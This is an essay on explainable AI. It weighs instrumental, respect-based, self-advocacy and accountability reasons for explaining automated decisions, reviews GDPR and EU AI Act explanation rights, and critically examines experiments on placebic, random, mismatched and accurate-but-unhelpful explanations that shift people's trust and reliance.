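On the instrumental view, an explanation is worth giving only if it serves some further purpose. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) makes this view precise. It holds that anyone who develops an explanation method has to settle what it explains (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), why (the goal) and how (the instrument). On this account, a designer ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the end set by the topic, stakeholder and goal, so she should start from the goal and work backwards.

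An applicant might be told, truthfully, that she would have got her loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This can help her contest the refusal, but it is a worse guide to getting approved next time because it leaves out what else might change if she raised her income. If she changes jobs to earn more, for example, she may lose the long employment record that the model also counted in her favour. The explanation therefore can't be judged without knowing what she wants to use it for.

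The best argument for the instrumental view is that a model can be described by endless true statements, and the instruction to "explain it" doesn't specify which ones to give. Buchholz complains that the EU's data protection law and its draft AI Act required transparency without specifying what the recipient should learn from it.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Buchholz discusses, argues that interpretability is a means to more fundamental goals, such as safety and non-discrimination, and that naming those goals opens up ways to reach them besides explanation. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model works on patients over 80 can test it on those patients, which may be more informative than even a large number of heatmaps. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similar view of medicine, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop models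 from generalising or clinicians from making good decisions with them.

Robbins argues against any general requirement that AI be explicable. He says an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that if we know this, we can write an ordinary program and don't need modern AI. This seems too strong. A doctor who knows that the collarbone is irrelevant to pneumonia can catch some of a model's errors, but still knows far too little to write a program that reads X-rays.

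The instrumental view doesn't require an explanation to bear on a decision. Buchholz allows understanding as an end, and he imagines a loan applicant who asks how the system works inside because she is interested in machine learning, though nothing she does has to depend on the answer. An applicant who will never borrow again could likewise be given an explanation simply because she wanted to know. But the instrumental view only covers which means suit which ends, so it can't settle whether the bank has any duty to satisfy her curiosity. That depends on what institutions owe to the people they judge.

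### Respect for the person judged

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations have value beyond what they help to achieve, because systems that no one can explain can be dehumanizing. He argues separately from participation, knowledge and actualization, and considers each argument sufficient by itself. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, treat explanation as a moral duty and think that an approach based on rights alone leaves out part of what matters morally.

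Participation seems to be a reason to explain things to people who still have something to take part in. Knowledge is a better reason in our applicant's case, because a bank formed a judgement about her and acted on it, and she doesn't know what the judgement was. Many people would resent not knowing, even if they could do nothing with the information.

Respect also leads to a different standard for what an explanation says. A bank that invents a reason wrongs the applicant even if the invented reason happens to leave her better off. The same goes for a placebic explanation, such as "This result reflects an analysis of your financial profile". An ideal decision-maker loses nothing by reading it, but if the point is to treat the applicant as someone who deserves an answer, it may be worse than silence, because it is presented as an answer without being one.

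It is harder to say how much explanation respect requires. If knowing how one was judged is good in itself, then more knowledge seems better, all the way to the weights on two hundred variables. Respect might plausibly require only the reasons a decent official would give in person, but then someone who understands the bank's lending policy might satisfy the duty without looking inside the model. And even if explanations are good in themselves, it doesn't follow that the bank must provide them at any cost.

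The bigger limitation for a designer is that this argument applies only to people whom a system judges. A doctor reading a pneumonia score is not being judged, so leaving out a heatmap does not dehumanize her, although her patient may have some claim to know what part the score played.

### Self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, grounds the duty to explain in a more practical concern, people's ability to engage in "informed self-advocacy". She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. A modern counterpart comes from Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find no one to explain their scores. Without an explanation, Vredenburgh argues, such people can't advocate for themselves by giving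 useful input into the rules, adjusting their conduct to meet them, or getting mistakes put right.

She argues that the interest is weighty enough to support a right to an explanation of opaque decisions only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as criminal courts, or that distribute goods people can't do without. Explanation must also protect the interest better than the alternatives do, and impose only burdens that everyone concerned could reasonably accept.

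One alternative is to give people evidence without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have a father like this and would have done nothing with the same evidence. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thought the test mattered.

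She therefore thinks institutions should state their rules and the reasons for them so that people can object. She thinks they should also describe what generally causes good and bad outcomes so that people can change what they do. Such explanations can work without any detail about the individual case. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it issued many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could see what had gone wrong and correct it.

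All these uses involve decisions, such as whether to appeal, comment on a proposed rule or take a different job. The value-of-information test covers them as long as the designer lists the affected person's actions as well as the loan officer's. It also covers the many people who read an explanation, find nothing wrong and do nothing, because the test averages over everything the explanation might reveal, as judged before anyone reads it. In one of Buchholz's examples, the explanation might reveal that the application contained transposed digits in the applicant's salary.

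Self-advocacy widens the set of people whose decisions count, but it doesn't show that a bank owes anyone information that bears on no decision. Our applicant has no appeal to make and no plans that depend on the bank's rules, so self-advocacy gives her no claim to the information, or a very weak one. Vredenburgh herself notes that people can't use an explanation of why they were refused benefits to overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process.

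Some philosophers doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation can help someone respond to a decision only if it is reliable and open to independent checking. When decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go along, these requirements conflict with accuracy, for people as well as AI systems, so demanding full explanations would make the decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz think that institutions sometimes owe such explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases there is no such right, even one based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those who hold power must be able to justify it to the people subject to it).

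Vredenburgh responds to the worry about accuracy by saying that the bank can keep its complex model and explain decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. She accepts that some of these rules will be somewhat inaccurate. That is a real drawback, because an applicant may base an appeal on a rule that the model didn't follow in her case. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. She would tolerate more abstract explanations for decisions about benefits such as jobs.

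### Public accountability

Accountability is a stronger reason to explain our applicant's rejection, although the explanation may not be for her. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that governing power must be something people can widely know about and challenge, and that opaque computational systems may make this impossible. If something similar holds for banks, a bank still has a duty to be able to account for its rejections when one applicant loses interest.

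Discrimination is the clearest case, because a single decision rarely reveals it. Vredenburgh describes how US employment law uses statistical patterns to detect it instead. Under a federal rule of thumb, a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and the employer then has to justify the procedure. No one can calculate that ratio from one person's explanation. The calculation requires the employer's records, and each applicant's file matters as part of that data.

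Accountability involves decisions too, as an instrumentalist would point out, since an auditor decides whether to approve a model and a court decides whether to award damages. But when the bank creates the file, it doesn't know who will read it or what they will be deciding, so it can't list the actions and payoffs that the value-of-information test requires. The file may also do some good even if nobody opens it, because a bank that expects questions has a reason to remove a factor it couldn't defend.

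### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court handling the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

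An expert appointed by that court recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that the agency supply a year of scores from the same rule so that CK could check the result.

The CJEU instead held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. For a credit profile, a court might accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

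The judges held that the main purpose of the information is to enable a person to express her point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and that she can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. They also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. They treated these meanings as complementary.

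A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to verify. If the agency tells CK that a different address would have raised her score, she has to trust the agency. The judgment only partly solves this problem. When a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases. But this procedure is for disputes about confidentiality, so it does not give every applicant an independent check on whether her explanation is true.

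The EU's AI Act adds duties to other recipients. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions with information that is "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", the organisations or people who use the systems. This information is meant to let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital would receive it with the system, but the quoted wording does not by itself require a chart beside every score.

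Article 86, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank therefore can't avoid giving an explanation by having a loan officer approve the model's recommendation.

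Some systems are exempt, including those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights, and BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, says it must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. But the main provision doesn't require people to show that they intend to challenge a decision, so an applicant with no plans to do so could still ask for an explanation if she meets the other conditions.

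The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 13 is among the postponed duties. The right to explanation is in a separate chapter, under remedies (European Commission, *Article 86*), so a deployer would be unwise to assume that the delay covers it. The GDPR's duties already apply.

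### Lessons from older disclosure rules

In the securities case *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide which facts a company must disclose to shareholders before a vote. It feared that if the threshold were too low, managers worried about liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Companies that deploy AI have the same incentive to disclose too much, since showing everything is safer than having to defend an omission.

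The court settled on a test that covers facts a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider important in deciding how to vote. It didn't require that the fact would have changed her vote, so it is looser than the value-of-information test. The note "taken in bed" was worth nothing to a doctor with only two options, but it might well pass the court's test because she would reasonably want to weigh it.

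Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil found in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that public disclosure policies work when the information becomes part of the routines of the people meant to use it. Los Angeles, for instance, has restaurants post their hygiene grades where customers can see them as they choose where to eat. An inspection report in a government office might contain more information but influence far fewer customers' choices.

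### A record apart from the decision display

Designers can meet most of these demands by putting information owed for accountability in a separate record that affected people, auditors and courts can consult when they need it. The screen that shows the advice should include only what could help the user decide, because extra detail there can lead people to follow advice more often without judging it any better.

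A loan officer's screen might warn that no one has verified the applicant's stated income. The bank's record would hold the model version, the data the model used, the score, the factors behind it, and the officer's decision with her reasons. The bank should save these when the decision is made, because if it reconstructs them a year later, it may have updated the model and describe the wrong version. It could use the same record to give the applicant a short explanation and a regulator the full file.

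A manufacturer could abuse the separation by putting an awkward fact, such as a high error rate for patients over 80, in a document that no doctor opens. If the fact could change what a doctor should do for her patient, she needs it on the screen, even if it is also in the record.

Keeping explanations in a record also costs more than the storage, because people tend not to use information that isn't part of their routine. Many won't know that they can ask for an explanation, or won't understand the one they get. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could ring a caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing, but, as a state senator quoted by Vredenburgh observed, "now they don't have anyone to call". An institution that moves its explanations into a record therefore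 has to pay people to audit it regularly and to answer questions by phone.

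## Recognising explanations that carry no information

In the pneumonia example, the sentence "This result reflects an analysis of image features" was worthless because the AI was right equally often with and without it. More generally, an explanation carries no information about the advice if

$$p(\text{advice right} \mid v) = p(\text{advice right})$$

for every form $v$ that the explanation can take. Strictly, this also has to hold within each group of cases that otherwise look the same to the user, because some signals are useful only in combination.

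An explanation may carry no information about a case because it is empty, random or mismatched. An empty explanation would fit any case, like a template sentence that software prints under every score. A random explanation varies from case to case by chance. A mismatched explanation is a real explanation of a different case, as when a database fault attaches one applicant's reasons to another's file.

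An ideal decision-maker would ignore all of these explanations. Researchers have given them to people to find out how much of an explanation's effect depends on its content.

### Empty explanations

In the best-known test of an empty reason, a researcher asked 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier to let the researcher go first (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, 1978). Some people heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which has the grammar of a reason but tells the listener nothing new. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one, according to *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues,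 2019).

People who retell this result often leave out the other half of the experiment, in which the researcher had 20 pages. There, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, and only the real one helped. The samples were also small, with 120 people across six conditions. Valerie Folkes (1985) challenged the idea that people grant small requests without thinking. She found that people were more willing to step aside for a reason outside the asker's control than for one within it, which suggests that they were listening to the reason.

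Eiband and colleagues adapted the small request to software. Thirty people in Germany, all with an IT background, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

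Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real group. Eight people in the placebic group felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real group.

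However, the placebic text did carry some information. It told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". Only the words after "since" are empty. The rest is a claim about the outcome, which people in the group without explanations never saw. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result but didn't want to disregard her tastes. Participants seem to have been responding to the claim about the outcome, and they might have done the same if the app had left out the words after it.

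Four out of ten against none is also weak evidence. Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

A designer can test whether an explanation carries any information by deleting everything the user already knows and everything that would appear whatever the output. In the nutrition app, this would leave little more than the promise, and the designer would then have to check whether it was true.

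In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a placebo without a promise and got a different result. They tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a school mathematics platform that recommended a new exercise after each of five that the pupils solved. Twelve pupils read that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Another twelve saw a real explanation, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. The other thirteen saw no explanation.

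The real explanations raised a combined trust score compared with both the placebo and no explanation. The score covered the platform's competence, benevolence, integrity and transparency, and whether pupils intended to return. The placebo made no significant difference on any measure, and the placebo group had the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity.

A study with groups of about twelve can easily miss a modest effect, so this result doesn't rule out a placebo effect on trust. But Eiband's groups were even smaller, and their answers about trust still differed widely from each other. An effect that large should have shown up among the pupils too. The missing promise may explain why it didn't, though the pupils were also a different age from Eiband's participants and were choosing exercises for themselves.

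*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both how satisfied people were with a chess tutor and how well they performed. Participants, recruited online, practised two tactics, forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). When a participant made a wrong move, the tutor recommended the best one. One group also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Another got an "actionable" one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

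The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50) or with the tutor (p = 0.85). Participants didn't rate the actionable explanations as having more explanatory power either. On a test measure that rewards fewer moves and less time, though, the actionable group scored 0.129 and the placebic group 0.102 (p = 0.024), a difference that a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

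Shymanski and colleagues' data don't support their expectation that any coherent explanation would please people more than none, though they still make a similar claim in their abstract. The group without explanations was no less satisfied, and its test score of 0.110 was not significantly below that of the group given actionable explanations. One possible reason is that people were annoyed when each explanation temporarily blurred the rest of the screen.

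The placebic explanations seemed to help during practice, when the group that received them scored 0.130 and the group without explanations scored 0.119 (p = 0.024). The message may simply have drawn attention to the recommended move.

All the scores come from 70 of the 97 people who took the test, because the researchers discarded unfinished attempts, attempts longer than five minutes and attempts with more than ten mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up or guessed, this filtering could have distorted the comparison.

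### Random highlights and random citations

A random heatmap is harder to dismiss than an empty sentence because it changes with each case and picks out something specific. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested random heatmaps in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every right answer. The AI judged 87% of the reviews correctly. Its heatmap highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model, with the heaviest in the darkest blue. The random heatmap looked the same but highlighted ten words chosen at random.

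Guo and colleagues estimate that random heatmaps increased accuracy by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10) and real ones by 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13). These are gains over people who saw the AI's label without a heatmap, not over people working alone. The published accuracies agree with this. Participants scored 61.9% with the label and 72.5% with the label and real heatmap, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. In Lai and Tan's control condition, participants saw only the review and were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would achieve and 21.4 points below the score with the label and real heatmap.

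Random highlights produced roughly two thirds of the gain from real ones, even though both groups had the AI's label. The two intervals overlap, so this fraction is very uncertain.

Random highlights can make people more accurate because the AI was much better at the task than they were. Anything that led participants to follow it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. They followed it in 78.7% of cases with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Suppose that someone followed the AI in 78.7% of cases but chose those cases by lottery. She would be right when she followed right advice or rejected wrong advice:

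$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 0.712$$

Participants with real heatmaps scored 72.5%, barely more than the lottery would give. Participants with random heatmaps scored about 69%, compared with 67.3% for the lottery. How often participants followed the AI can therefore explain nearly all of their accuracy, without any skill in choosing when to follow it. If the AI had been wrong most of the time, the same shift in reliance would have made them less accurate.

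Lai and Tan compared five conditions with a label. In all five, participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice, which suggests some selective reliance. But the difference was statistically significant in only two, and one of those was the random heatmap. Randomly chosen words can't have helped anyone spot the AI's mistakes, so the selectivity in that condition must have come from the review itself or from luck.

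Participants followed the AI significantly more with real heatmaps than with random ones, so the content of the highlights mattered. Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people can get valuable information from the highlighted words, but the real highlights may have been more persuasive only because they looked more sensible.

Random citations can also raise trust. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when they checked the citations, perhaps because checking exposed the bad ones. But participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to. The experiment measured reported trust, which may not predict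 whether someone would act on the answer.

### Explanations written for another case

A mismatched explanation can be fluent and sensible. The reader may even learn something true from it about how the model generally works, but it doesn't help her decide whether to follow this particular advice.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Language models turned the SHAP values behind each forecast into a short text. Judges then estimated the forecast's error by choosing one of four bands, from under 5% to at least 30%, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw no text, the text for that week, or a text for a different week. In every condition, they also saw the input data, the SHAP values and figures for the model's overall accuracy.

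| Text | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are well within chance (p = 0.71). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because only real text raised confidence significantly compared with no text (p = 0.002), while the result for swapped text was borderline (p = 0.051). Real and swapped text did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), but this doesn't establish that their effects were equal. The three mean confidence ratings lie within 0.14 of a point of each other on a five-point scale.

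In another experiment in the same paper, with the same task and information, adding the real text raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant (p = 0.62). Accuracy fell from 0.417 to 0.392. If the effect of real text varies this much between experiments, a borderline result for swapped text is weak evidence.

More importantly, the judges were language models standing in for non-expert readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged the forecasts and also wrote the explanations. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are still needed. A person might skim the explanation and miss that it describes a cold December week while the figures on the screen are for July, or might notice at once. The 600 judgments in the table also come from only two models judging the same 60 weeks, so we can't infer from them how readers in general would respond.

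### When worthless explanations put people off

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people what they call "bogus explanations" of an AI's advice, which were plausible but had no basis in how the advice came about, and found that fewer people followed the advice. Eighty participants read the lyrics and heard 20-second extracts of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, then guessed whether each had come first or last. They could change their answers after seeing the AI's predictions.

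The supposed AI was a program that contradicted about half of each participant's right answers and chose its remaining predictions so that exactly half of all its predictions were correct. If a participant had seven right answers, for example, the program contradicted three of them. Half of the participants also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify each prediction with a randomly chosen line from the lyrics. One explanation used the "determination and perseverance" in a line to justify the prediction that the song would win.

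Participants who were given explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance. This was the right response, since the AI was no more accurate than a coin flip and most participants could do better alone. The result is direct evidence against the idea that people will accept any advice that comes with a "because".

However, the groups already differed before anyone saw a prediction. Those who would later get explanations got 70% of their first answers right, compared with 63% in the other group, and they took significantly longer. Spillner and colleagues attribute this to chance. People who are more careful or more knowledgeable may be harder to sway, so the explanations may not have caused all of the difference in agreement.

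The participants with explanations also reported more trust in the AI, even though fewer of them followed its advice. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so this could easily be a fluke. If it isn't, we can't tell from the higher trust that Eiband and Ding found whether people would follow the advice more often.

Nourani and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations*, showed participants an image classifier with explanations that either agreed with human logic or didn't. Participants who saw the meaningless explanations underestimated the system's accuracy. Ooge and colleagues note that this conflicts with Eiband's finding.

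The highlights led participants to underestimate the system's accuracy, but their reasoning was sensible. A classifier that seems to recognise a dog by the carpet it is lying on may well fail on a dog that is outdoors.

### Whether users can see that the content is wrong

These results may differ because only some worthless explanations are visibly wrong. Most people know which part of a picture shows the dog. Spillner's participants had heard the songs and formed their own opinions, so they could tell when a line of lyrics was a poor reason for a prediction. Some of the explanations also praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told the AI was trained only on the artist's name, country and lyrics.

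Lai and Tan's participants had much less basis for judging the explanations. Few people know which words indicate a fake review, so a random selection may look as good as the real one. Eiband's placebic text said that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation, which no one using a nutrition app could disprove.

| Study | Worthless content | What readers could notice | Effect compared with no explanation |
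|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | "Calculated by the algorithm", plus a promise | Nothing false | More trust; 4 of 10 chose the salad, against 0 |
| Ooge and colleagues | "What Wiski's algorithm calculated" | Nothing false | No significant difference in trust |
| Shymanski and colleagues | "The most advantageous" move | Nothing false | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Lai and Tan | Random words | Little, without knowing the signs of a fake | Followed the AI more often |
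| Lukassen and colleagues | Text for another week | A mismatch with the figures shown | Slightly more confidence, borderline; judges were language models |
| Spillner and colleagues | Reasons based on a random line | A poor fit with the song | Followed the AI less often, but reported more trust |
| Nourani and colleagues | Explanations that defy human logic | An obvious error | Rated the system as less accurate |

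This account explains the two negative results, but not everything in the table. The pupils and the chess players had nothing false to notice, yet the empty text still didn't persuade them. Content that isn't visibly wrong can therefore raise trust or reliance, but it doesn't always. In Lukassen's experiment, the judges could have found the mismatch, but their confidence didn't fall.

The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures, so something else could account for the pattern. A better test would give similar people the same task and vary only how easily they could see that an explanation was worthless.

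Lai and Tan tested something close to an uninformative explanation. They told some participants that the AI had "an accuracy of approximately 50%". This was false, but anyone who believed it had no reason to follow the AI, since guessing between two options is also right half the time. These participants still outperformed people who saw only the AI's predicted label, because they followed the AI more often. Another group was told the same thing, with the added words "correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement with the AI was about 10% lower, and not significantly different from that of people who saw the label alone. Restating the same claim in a form that was easier to understand was enough to remove the effect.

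An explanation can also make a visible problem harder to notice. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model distorted data, with unusually low electricity use in cold weeks and high use in warm ones. They then asked the language models to judge whether each forecast was reliable. The odd figures were visible in every case, but the judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one. These explanations did carry information, since they described how the model had used the distorted data, but they presented the results as if nothing were wrong.

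If people reject worthless explanations only when they notice errors in them, those who know least about the task have the least protection. A loan applicant, for instance, may have no way to tell an invented reason from a real one. Experts would also be a poor guide to whether a worthless explanation would mislead the public, because they might reject it for an error that most users would never notice.

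## Recognising true information that does not help

Deleting whatever is familiar or the same in every case exposes an empty explanation, but it doesn't remove accurate information that is superfluous. For example, a loan officer might see a chart comparing an applicant's income with other people's. The chart changes from case to case and probably tells her something she didn't know, and someone who checked its figures against the bank's records would find no errors.

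A reviewer can recognise true information that doesn't help only by comparing each item with a particular decision. Suppose an official has to decide whether a model treats women fairly. The number of records in its training data may be accurate and new to her, but it could be the same for a fair model and an unfair one, so it doesn't help her decide. The reviewer can ask whether each item would look different if the user's worry were justified. This takes longer than checking facts, because the reviewer has to know who will use the screen and what they will be deciding. The reviewer also has to consider what is missing, since a selection of true statements can leave a false impression.

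### An unfair model with an accurate display

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an extreme model using the records of 20,000 people who sat the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass, regardless of grades, class rank or anything else about them.

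The researchers recruited participants online and asked them to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. One group of 28 people saw only this information. A second group, of 27, also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group, of 28, saw those statistics as well as histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information shown to the three groups was correct.

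People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also followed it in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3%. If these are percentages of the model's errors, as overreliance is usually measured, then agreement with wrong advice was 14.0 points higher and overall agreement was 13.1 points higher. The extra material seems to have made people rely on the model more, with no sign that it helped them choose when to follow it.

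The fullest display also raised trust ratings, from 16.8 with the sparest display to 25.3. The middle group's rating of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the sparest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. That group was also the most likely to complain that important information was missing.

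In all three groups, every candidate the model failed was a Black man, which was a clue to its rule. But no participant worked out the rule, and only three, one in each group, came somewhat close. One participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

### How accurate items misled people

Correll and colleagues designed the displays around four techniques. One was to overwhelm people with far more detail than a yes/no prediction needs. Another was to appeal to authority by naming a prestigious university, giving the size of the dataset and calling the model an "AI system", although a programmer could write the model in one line of code.

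They also cherry-picked, leaving out measures such as feature importance scores that would have revealed the model's dependence on race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results but not the model's predictions. A user looking at a Black candidate could therefore see similar people who had passed, without learning that the model would have predicted failure for every Black man among them.

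The last technique encouraged "folk algorithms", the rough theories that people form about how a system works. The display showed every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. A user who saw a low grade next to a prediction of failure could easily assume that the grade had led to the prediction.

The accuracy figure is the most instructive item because designers routinely show such figures. The model was right for 93.7% of candidates, but a rule that passed everyone would have been right for 94.8%. The two disagree only about Black men, all of whom the model predicts will fail. Because the simpler rule is right more often, more Black men in the data must have passed than failed. The difference is 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people out of 20,000.

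So the model was worse than no model, and the statistic, though accurate, hid this because it was given without a comparison. Even with the comparison, it would not have shown which people the model got wrong. Breaking down the predictions by race and gender would have revealed the rule immediately.

| Item | Could it help predict this candidate's result? | Could it help judge whether the model is fair? |
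|---|---|---|
| The university behind the model | Slightly, as a sign of competence | No |
| Accuracy of 93.7% | Yes, if the user also knows the pass rate | Not without figures for each group |
| Histograms of the candidate's scores | Yes, since grades are informative | No, and they suggest that the model used the scores |
| Real results of similar candidates | Yes | Only with the model's predictions beside them |

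### How much the experiment shows

Much of the extra material could therefore have helped with the participants' task. Someone who doesn't know the pass rate and learns that a model is right 93.7% of the time has a good reason to follow it more often, so higher agreement alone doesn't prove that the display fooled anyone. The case against the display is stronger for fairness, where none of the additions helped and fewer people raised concerns.

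Yet the fairness ratings only partly support this. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 with the display that gave the least information and 4.8 with each of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.035). Ratings of gender bias, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly. Correll and colleagues point out that all the averages moved in the same direction, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, this could have happened by chance.

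The fullest display added histograms and similar candidates together, so we can't tell which of them raised agreement, or whether people were responding to the amount of material. The pooled figure of 69.5% doesn't isolate any rise in agreement from accuracy statistics. Because the experiment had no fair model for comparison, we also can't tell whether the display persuades people equally well whatever the model is like.

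*Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "trust junk" for a visualization that someone uses to raise trust although it has "no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data". A decorative animation of a glowing brain would fit this definition, but the accuracy figure in the bar-exam study would not, since it describes the real model's performance on real data. Correll and colleagues widened the term to cover accurate displays that raise trust without helping anyone assess the model.

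The wider meaning is more useful because designers often add data but rarely invent it. It is also harder to apply, because the same chart may be junk to an auditor looking for discrimination but useful to someone predicting an exam result.

Wall and colleagues didn't think trust-building features were bad in themselves. They reviewed 65 papers and found nine common claims about what fosters trust, including high accuracy, information about a model's origins, and more views of the data. They compare these features to knobs that a designer can turn up too far. They also suggest that trust junk may have benefits, just as decoration can make a chart easier to remember. But a feature that makes people more comfortable with a good model will probably do the same for a bad one, unless the feature looks different in the two cases.

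### When an accurate explanation lowers reliance

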